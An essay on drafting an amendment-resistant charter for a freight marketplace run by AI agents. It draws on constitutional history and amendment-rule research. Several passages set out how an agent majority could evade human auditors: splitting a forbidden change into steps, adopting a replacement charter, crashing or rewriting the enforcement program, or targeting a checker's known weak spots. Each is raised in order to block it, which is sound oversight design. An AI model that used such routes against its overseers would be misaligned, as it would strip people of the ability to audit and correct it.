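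Schreiner's view is better for this kind of charter. If the arbitrator may look at only one step at a time, a majority can divide any forbidden change into permitted steps. The two-step repeal is the simplest example. Judging steps by their combined effect gives the arbitrator a lot of discretion, and firms won't always be able to predict the result. But if the arbitrator gets it wrong, a harmless admission goes to the ratifiers and is delayed by a few weeks.

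### Starting again

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781. Any change needed the approval of Congress and then of all 13 state legislatures. In 1782, Rhode Island alone defeated a plan to let Congress levy a 5% duty on imports, and New York ended a second attempt in 1786.

In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. Delegates from twelve states, all but Rhode Island, wrote a new constitution instead. It was to take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states had approved it. That bypassed both the state legislatures and the need for unanimity. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788, and the new government started work the following spring with eleven states.

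The old rule also required the consent of Congress, which sent the proposed Constitution to the states within two weeks without recommending it. That Congress last had a quorum in October 1788. North Carolina joined in November 1789. Rhode Island held out until 29 May 1790, when its convention ratified by 34 votes to 32, eleven days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. All 13 states eventually consented, but the last two were choosing between joining and being foreign countries.

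James Madison, who had drafted much of the Constitution, defended bypassing the unanimity rule of the Articles of Confederation in *The Federalist*. He thought it absurd to let one small state decide the fate of the other twelve, and argued that the states had broken the Articles so often that none could hold the others to them. Few people today regret the result. It is an uncomfortable case for anyone drafting a veto. The unanimity rule had blocked a change that nearly everyone wanted, which gave people a good reason to abandon the Articles altogether.

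Seventy agents could do the same by adopting "Freight Charter 2", which has no auditors and takes effect when three firms have signed. The old charter would stay in force, and the two remaining firms could stay under it in a marketplace with hardly any loads, but they would probably sign the new one eventually.

The charter can define its own replacement as an amendment, which gives an arbitrator or a court a rule to apply. But the Articles of Confederation also had a clear rule, and it didn't protect Rhode Island. A stronger safeguard is to withhold the old marketplace's property from the new charter. The Confederation owned little that the states needed, but a freight exchange has customer deposits, years of booking records, carrier ratings, a name that hauliers know and the keys that validate contracts. An independent trustee could hold all of these, with a duty to release them only when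 the required ratifiers consent. If the agents leave and rebuild everything on another system, this charter won't bind them, and only their firms or the law can restrain them.

These answers could join clause 1:

> Any rule, contract, budget or emergency measure that has this effect needs the same consent, as does any charter that would replace this one. The arbitrator judges a series of steps by their combined effect. Practice and silence do not change the meaning of a protected word. If a protected word is unclear, it has the meaning that gives the auditors more access. The marketplace provides payments, credentials and records only for contracts that the auditors can read in full.

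### Blocking a change or punishing it

A clause that declares an unauthorised change void may not stop the change from being carried out. Russia's central bank may still win its case, but it will have been unable to use its reserves in the meantime. Arthur Trethowan and his colleagues avoided this problem in New South Wales because the judges acted before the bills could go to the Governor for assent.

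Ghoroghi's distinction between making violations impossible and detecting and punishing them afterwards comes from research on multi-agent systems. In his imaginary office block, every command must pass a checking program before it reaches a machine. The operator agent's first plan would have warmed the top floor to a predicted 27.5 degrees. Because the program's model could be wrong by one degree either way, the program assumed 28.5, which is above the absolute ceiling of 28, and blocked the command to the cooling plant. The revised plan gave a predicted 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 at worst, and went through. With only a fine to deter it, the operator could still have overheated the rooms and paid.

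People check the building's carbon budget later against the meters, and agents that keep exceeding it get a worse reputation and are eventually excluded. He doesn't block commands to enforce this budget, because one afternoon's emissions are small and the forecast is too uncertain to justify stopping one. He blocks commands where the harm is immediate, where it falls on people who can't renegotiate, and where the program can check in time.

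By those criteria, a change that shuts out the auditors should be blocked. The harm may take months to appear, but the drivers have no chance to renegotiate, and an amendment takes weeks, which leaves plenty of time to check it. Penalties also have a weakness here that they don't have in the building, because the change makes its own detection less likely. Suppose private messages are worth €100,000 to the agents' firms, and the fine for cutting off the auditors is €500,000. If the auditors had a 90% chance of detecting the change, the expected fine would be €450,000 and the firms would lose money by making it. But if shutting out the auditors cuts that chance to 10%, the expected fine is €50,000 and the firms come out ahead. Any offence that disables the people who would detect it reduces its own expected penalty in the same way.

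A sanction also works only on an agent that values what the marketplace can take away, and an agent that its firm will soon replace with a fresh copy has no reputation to lose.

In the marketplace, the block could work by keeping the settings that implement oversight (message copying, the auditors' access and their power to cancel credentials) in one place that no agent can write to. Anyone who wanted to change them would submit the new settings with the amendment, the arbitrator's ruling and the ratifiers' signatures. A program would count the signatures that match keys the arbitrator has registered, and confirm that 30 days have passed and that the ratifiers signed this exact text. If anything were missing, the old settings would stay.

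Most of this is easier than predicting a temperature, because a signature is either valid or not. The hard part is checking whether the new settings do what the signed text describes. A program can get that wrong, so two engineers who don't work for the firms should each check it separately. The marketplace still needs audits and fines for cases that locking the settings can't prevent, such as agents arranging prices over an outside email account.

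### Governing the checker

Because the checker can be wrong, Ghoroghi wants people to treat it as an institution that can wrongly allow or wrongly forbid an action, and that has duties because of this. It should publish its margin of error and log each decision with the version of the model it used. An agent that thinks a refusal is mistaken could appeal to human adjudicators, who would use the checker's record of past errors as evidence, and a party harmed by a wrongful refusal would get compensation. He leaves open how to audit the checker.

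He also recognises that publishing the margin creates a problem, because agents that know where the checker is weak will aim for that spot. A model accurate enough for ordinary use may therefore fail against them. In the building, the checker assumes the worst case within its margin, so agents gain nothing from knowing it. The marketplace's equivalent is to block every doubtful change and send it to the arbitrator. That will annoy people who have submitted harmless changes, so the arbitrator should answer within a few days.

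The most direct way around the consent rule is to change the program that enforces it. Ghoroghi notes that entrenchment means nothing if someone can silently alter the enforcement layer, and asks for version control with a record of every change. The marketplace's clause 7 already protects its measuring instruments, and it should list this program among them so that any change needs the ratifiers' consent. Security repairs can't wait 30 days, though. An engineer appointed by the arbitrator could install one immediately if the repaired program gives the same answers as the old one on a stored set of past and invented cases. Those cases should include attempts modelled on the file-format rule, the storm emergency and the five tiny firms. The auditors would see the old and new code the same day.

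The charter must also settle what happens when the program breaks down. If changes went through unchecked during a breakdown, an agent majority could avoid the consent rule by crashing the program, so the old settings should stay in force until it works again. This could leave the marketplace stuck with a fault in the oversight settings, such as one that floods the auditors with duplicate messages. Two people, one from the auditors and one from the drivers' association, could then override the block for 72 hours. After that, the old settings return unless the ratifiers have approved a permanent change.

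Whoever runs the servers can bypass all of these safeguards, because a person with physical access can replace the program and its log together. If one of the firms runs them, the block depends on the honesty of a party that would save money without audits. The marketplace should rent its servers from a company with no freight business, under a contract that the arbitrator signs and only the arbitrator can end. The auditors should keep their own daily copy of the program and log on another company's machines.

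## Measuring and limiting the cost of rigidity

Nearly every safeguard in the marketplace's charter also blocks or slows changes that people have good reasons to want. With the probabilities used earlier, four of the five firms and the drivers' association would consent to a useful amendment 83% of the time. The amendment needs the same consents again after its trial year. If the ratifiers decided afresh with the same probabilities, only 68% of useful amendments would pass both rounds. Ratifiers who have watched an amendment work for a year would probably consent more often, though.

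Suppose the oversight clause tells the auditors to suspend any agent that alters a load's temperature record. A new type of refrigerated trailer rewrites that record every hour, so its agents keep getting suspended, at a cost of €3,000 a day. Everyone wants to correct the clause. The ratifiers must wait 30 days before they sign, which costs €90,000, and if the last consent arrives on day 90, the cost reaches €270,000. If the drivers misread the text and refuse, the twelve-month wait before the agents can try again costs over €1 million. The drivers' association could also ask for something in return for its signature, since the amendment can't pass without it. A single firm has less leverage because the consent of the other four is enough.

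So rigidity can cost the marketplace useful changes, keep errors in force, delay the changes that do pass, and let ratifiers extract concessions.

### Weighing harm against the cost of agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists Buchanan and Tullock, proposes a way to decide how much agreement a rule should require, based on two kinds of cost. External costs are those a person expects to bear because of other people's actions, and decision-making costs are those of taking part in the group's decisions. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they disappear under unanimity because nobody can impose anything on anyone else. Decision-making costs rise, steeply near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can bargain.

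Buchanan and Tullock point out in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision-making costs mattered. The best rule has the lowest sum of decision-making costs and external costs. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they locate it where requiring one more person's agreement reduces external costs by exactly as much as it raises decision-making costs.

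The marketplace can do the same calculation for each clause. Suppose the agents adopt three useful amendments and one harmful one a year. Blocking a useful amendment costs €100,000, and each ratifier spends €5,000 studying each amendment. As before, the ratifiers decide independently, and each approves a useful amendment with probability 0.9. A firm approves a harmful one with probability 0.5, and the drivers approve it with probability 0.1. A harmful amendment to the oversight clause costs €2 million. A harmful amendment to the freight codes costs €20,000, because the agents can reverse it the following week.

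| Who must consent | Useful amendments lost | Ratifiers' time | Harm to oversight | Total, oversight clause | Total, freight codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Agents and drivers | 30 | 20 | 200 | 250 | 52 |
| Agents, drivers and four firms | 52 | 120 | 38 | 210 | 172 |
| Agents, drivers and all five firms | 141 | 120 | 6 | 267 | 261 |

The figures are in thousands of euros a year. The oversight clause does best when amendments need the consent of the drivers and four firms, and the freight codes do best when the agents can change them alone. The amounts are invented, and the best rule for the oversight clause depends on how much damage a harmful amendment would do. If the damage were below about €1.5 million, requiring only the drivers' consent would be cheaper. Above about €5.7 million, it would pay to require the consent of all five firms,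 provided that the firms decide independently.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument concerns a member of the group who will win some votes and lose others. A motorist who shares the road with the marketplace's lorries has no vote there. All her costs are external, and even requiring all 100 agents to agree would not remove them, because unanimity protects only people who have a vote. A firm that considered only its own interests would leave her out and choose too weak a rule. The drafter has to include her losses, although nobody choosing the rule will bear them.

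### Do strict rules keep amendments rare?

The sum assumes that requiring more consents stops more amendments. Scholars of national constitutions disagree about whether it does.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton analysed 790 current and past constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They split each amendment procedure into parts, such as the size of the majority required, the number of bodies that must approve, and whether courts review the result. None of these reliably predicted how often a country amended its constitution, and some had the opposite of the expected relationship, with larger required majorities associated with more amendments. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Ginsburg and Melton treat this as a measure of "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, whatever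 the issue.

Other scholars find the idea of amendment culture more convincing than Ginsburg and Melton's measure of it. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), doubt that a single number can capture it. In Britain, they argue, politicians' self-restraint protects the constitution without any special amendment rule. Greece holds an election between the two votes on an amendment, but voters choose a party for its general programme and hardly think about the amendment. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, found that the previous constitution's amendment rate was no longer a robust predictor once they included survey-based measures of national attitudes for 54 countries. Their surveys go back to IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, which makes them weak evidence of how a nation feels about its constitution.

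Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, argues instead that amendment rules are important. Most democracies that replaced their constitution kept the old amendment rule, so the past amendment rate partly reflects that rule, and a regression that includes the past rate will attribute the rule's effect to culture. He tested this on simulated data in which three rules had known positive effects. With 100 simulated countries, none of the three estimated effects was statistically significant, two had the wrong sign, and the regression overstated the influence of the past rate.

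Tsebelis measures rigidity by adding up the share of votes an amendment needs in each elected body that must approve it. A simple majority in parliament adds 0.5, and so does a referendum. In Greece, one parliament must approve by three fifths and the next by a simple majority, so the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For a parliament with two chambers, the score increases with the difference between their party shares. Germany needs two thirds in both chambers, and the difference is 0.281, so its score is 2/3 × 1.281 ≈ 0.85. A minor hurdle such as a quorum adds 0.01, and an alternative procedure subtracts 0.01.

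In his 2021 article on 94 democracies, Tsebelis found rigidity scores from 0.5 to 1.51, with an average of 0.88. The average country amended its constitution in 28% of its democratic years. Countries whose rigidity was one standard deviation (0.27) higher amended less often, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.0003) but modest. Rigidity is the only explanatory variable, so its standardised coefficient of −0.335 means that it accounts for about 11% of the variation between countries in how often they amend.

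He expects the rule to explain only part of the variation, because a strict rule keeps amendments rare whatever politicians want, but a flexible rule only allows them. Flexible rules are therefore necessary but not sufficient for frequent and important amendments. (Some passages in his work state this the other way round, but the argument behind them is the same.) India and Spain both have fairly flexible rules by his measure, but India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's.

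He therefore used a heteroskedastic regression, which lets the rule affect both the average amendment rate and how widely countries vary around it. He also asked country experts to sort amendments into three grades of importance. As rigidity increased, both the average and the variation fell. Adding the rule improved the model's fit for all amendments (p = 0.008), and the evidence was stronger for the important ones (p < 0.001). The 2025 book repeats the analysis with 103 democracies and finds the same pattern.

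Tsebelis seems to have the better statistical argument, and his restriction to democracies makes sense. But his result doesn't prove that the rules caused the stability. Countries may have chosen strict rules because they already wanted a stable constitution. And if the rule explains 11% of the variation, habits, parties and events could explain much of the rest.

### From countries to agents

If the firms and the drivers counted as elected bodies in Tsebelis's index, the marketplace's protected clauses would score 0.7 for the agents, 0.8 for the firms and 0.5 for a majority in the drivers' association. The total of 2.0 is far above the strictest democracy's 1.51, so the national data suggest that amendments will be rare but can't show how such a charter would work in practice.

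The data also can't show whether the missing amendments would have been good, since a country may go twenty years without an amendment either because it is contented or because it is paralysed. And they come from parliaments whose members disagree, whereas the marketplace's agents may all vote alike.

The model the agents run on may be their equivalent of culture. In Emergence World, the same 70% rule led to many new articles in the Claude town and none in the Grok town. This fits both Tsebelis's view that a flexible rule allows change but doesn't guarantee it, and Ginsburg and Melton's view that attitudes decide how much change there is. A nation's attitudes usually take decades to change, but firms could change attitudes in the marketplace overnight by switching models.

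Tsebelis found that longer constitutions change more often than their amendment rules would predict, and this may carry over to charters for AI agents. The finding is tentative because he used cruder measures of rigidity than his later index, but it is a reason to keep the protected clauses short and leave details to ordinary rules.

The marketplace should also collect its own data. For each amendment, the arbitrator can record when the agents adopted it, when each ratifier answered, and the reasons for any refusal. Once a year, three freight experts with no stake in the marketplace could read the refused amendments, without knowing who refused them, and say which they would have accepted. If they would have accepted most, the rule is too strict or the ratifiers need better advice. Concessions are harder to count because people hide them. If the drivers sign an amendment on day 85, a week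 after the firms raise waiting-time pay, the arbitrator should ask why.

### Twenty amendments and four reviews

Agents can write amendments much faster than people can consider them. The ten Claude agents in Emergence World made 58 proposals in 15 days, and 100 agents at the same rate per agent would make about 39 a day. Most would concern bidding or delivery and need no outside consent. But even if only 20 a year needed it, ratifiers who studied one amendment at a time and took three months over each would finish only four a year.

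If *a* amendments arrive each year and the ratifiers review *r* of them, the backlog after *t* years is (*a* − *r*) × *t*. With 20 arrivals and 4 reviews a year, 16 amendments are waiting after one year and 48 after three. A new amendment would then wait twelve years for review. Doubling the reviews to eight a year still leaves 36 amendments waiting after three years. The limit of four submissions a year would prevent a backlog for the ratifiers, but the agents would have 16 amendments a year that they couldn't submit.

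A queue can form even if the ratifiers have spare capacity. If three amendments arrive in an average year, at random times, and each review takes exactly three months, an amendment takes about seven and a half months on average from arrival to decision. If review times also vary randomly around a three-month average (with an exponential distribution, as in the usual queueing model), the average time to a decision is a year.

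Sending the ratifiers fewer amendments is better than hurrying them, because hurried ratifiers would start to sign without reading. Of the 20, perhaps five tighten oversight for all agents and can take effect on adoption. Another twelve might only change a number, such as how many days the marketplace keeps its logs, and the charter could let the agents set such numbers within limits. That would leave three a year. The arbitrator could also move an amendment to the front of the queue if the auditors ask for it, as they would with the refrigerated trailers. The auditors are unlikely to ask for a change that weakens them, so their request is some evidence that the amendment is harmless, though it would still need the ratifiers' consent.

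### The review conference that never met

A charter can also schedule a general review of its own text. Article 109 of the UN Charter does this, and was part of the 1945 compromise over the permanent members' veto. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a review conference, in which each state has one vote. If nobody had called one before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question would go on the agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then decide to hold it.

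*Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the Assembly decided in November 1955 that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the following month, although the Soviet Union voted against. A committee was supposed to propose a date, but it kept recommending delay through the 1960s, and 71 years after the decision no conference has been held. The clause guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, and that vote set no date. Governments also had little reason to insist on a conference, because the permanent members could refuse to ratify whatever it proposed.

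The idea of a UN Charter review conference has recently come back. The Article 109 Coalition, which campaigns for one, grew out of a meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi in 2024 and started formally in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in November 2024. The Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, did the same in June 2026, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that Romania also called for one at the General Assembly. Under the campaign's timetable, given in the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, the Assembly would call the conference in 2027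 and it would start in 2030.

The permanent members can't veto the conference itself, and the Council's ten elected members could supply all nine votes needed to call it. But any amendment it proposed would need ratification under Article 108, so any one permanent member could block it. Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crises*, which favours the campaign, admits this and adds that a review could end in an amendment that narrows the UN's role. Ryan thinks the conference would be worthwhile even if it amended nothing, because the permanent members would have to answer the other states' demands in public.

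The marketplace's charter should set the date of its review, with no vote on whether to hold it. New York's constitution similarly requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether they want a constitutional convention. In 2017 more than four fifths voted no, but the legislature couldn't avoid asking. The marketplace's arbitrator could open a review every second March, in which the agents, the auditors and each ratifier may propose amendments. This would be new for the auditors and the firms, since the draft charter otherwise gives them no way to propose amendments.

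A review can't produce agreement when the agents and the drivers want opposite things. If the review fails, the old text should stay in force. The one-page limit on amendments should also apply here, because 100 agents could otherwise overwhelm the drivers with proposals within an hour.

### What replaces a clause that lapses

An expiry date also forces people to reconsider a clause, but its effect depends on which rule applies afterward. Canada's Charter of Rights lets a federal or provincial parliament override certain rights for up to five years at a time. If the parliament does nothing, the override ends and the rights apply again. Quebec's parliament used the override in 2019 for a law that bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols, and renewed it in 2024. The expiry date did not restore the rights, but the government had to defend the override again in a public vote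 in parliament.

| What lapses | What applies afterwards | Who gains if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The oversight clause | Nothing | The agents |
| An amendment that narrows the audits | The older, wider audits | The drivers |
| Extra checks that the agents adopted for a year | The ordinary audits | The agents, but only back to the old level |
| The definition of "log" | Whatever the arbitrator thinks the word means | Whoever argues better |

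The second and third rows show safe uses of an expiry date. A drafter who wants one elsewhere should write down the text that will replace the clause when it lapses and check that the auditors could accept that text indefinitely.

Expiry dates also create work. Under the draft charter, each amendment needs a second signature after its trial year, so three new amendments a year mean three renewals as well. Even if a renewal takes only a third as long as a first review, the ratifiers have four reviews' worth of work a year, which is exactly as much as they can do. If some reviews run long, a queue forms that they never quite clear. The marketplace should pay for enough staff to do six reviews a year, while keeping the limit of four new amendments. The average wait would then be about half a year, even with randomly varying review times.

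### Numbers the agents may set

Constitutions often leave details to others. Tsebelis gives the example of the phrase "according to the law", which leaves a question to the legislature. In France, an ordinary law sets the voting system for parliament. The government switched to proportional representation in 1985, and its successor switched back in 1986. Slovenia's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to change the voting system. Greece has a cleverer rule, under which a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two thirds of parliament support it, and otherwise at the election after that. A party that can't be sure who will be ahead two elections from now has less reason to rig the rules.

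In the marketplace, the Greek delay would work for rules that set one firm against another, such as how to break a tie between two bids. It would not work for oversight, because the agents know they will dislike suspensions as much next year as they do now.

For oversight, humans have to set the limits on what the agents can change. In Ghoroghi's office block, for example, the agents can shift the comfort band but not the 28-degree ceiling. Suppose the charter lets the agents choose how long the marketplace keeps logs, between 30 and 360 days. The drivers should assume the agents will choose 30, since storage costs money and old logs cause trouble. They should sign only if they would accept a fixed rule of 30 days.

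Ranges that look harmless one at a time can also cause harm together. Suppose the agents can also decide how soon a firm must report a damaged load, between 2 and 45 days. If they allow 45 days for reports but keep logs for 30, the evidence can be gone before the auditors hear about the damage. The arbitrator should test every combination of extreme values before the ratifiers sign. Three settings have eight such combinations, but ten have 1,024. A program could check them all, but the drivers couldn't easily judge the result, which is a good reason to delegate few settings.

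### Emergency rules that only tighten

The draft charter already treats emergency measures that weaken the auditors as amendments. The only exception is a 48-hour pause in copying messages, which the auditors may grant. Measures that strengthen oversight can take effect faster. If the auditors discover that a faulty update makes agents accept drivers without valid licences, they should be able to require a human signature on every new contract without waiting for 70 agents to agree.

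Such powers can outlast the reason for them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and wrote several of its measures into ordinary law when it ended in 2017. Auditors may also be too cautious, since people will blame them for an accident but not for a load of lettuce that rots at the depot. If the signatures cost the marketplace €30,000 a day, a fortnight costs €420,000. If they would prevent €2 million of damage in a real emergency, requiring them for the full fortnight is worthwhile only if the auditors are right more than about one time in five.

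These sentences could join clause 2, the oversight clause:

> The agents may set how many days the marketplace keeps logs, from 180 to 720. In an emergency, the auditors may impose stricter checks on all agents alike for up to 14 days, and for no more than 28 days in a year unless the ratifiers consent. When the checks end, the earlier rules return. On 1 March every second year, the arbitrator opens a review of this charter, in which the agents, the auditors and each ratifier may propose amendments. These need the same votes and consents as any other amendment.

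In a bad year, the 28-day limit could run out while lorries with unlicensed drivers are still on the road. The auditors could still use their ordinary power to suspend any agent, which would stop the dangerous contracts but be more disruptive than asking a human to sign them.
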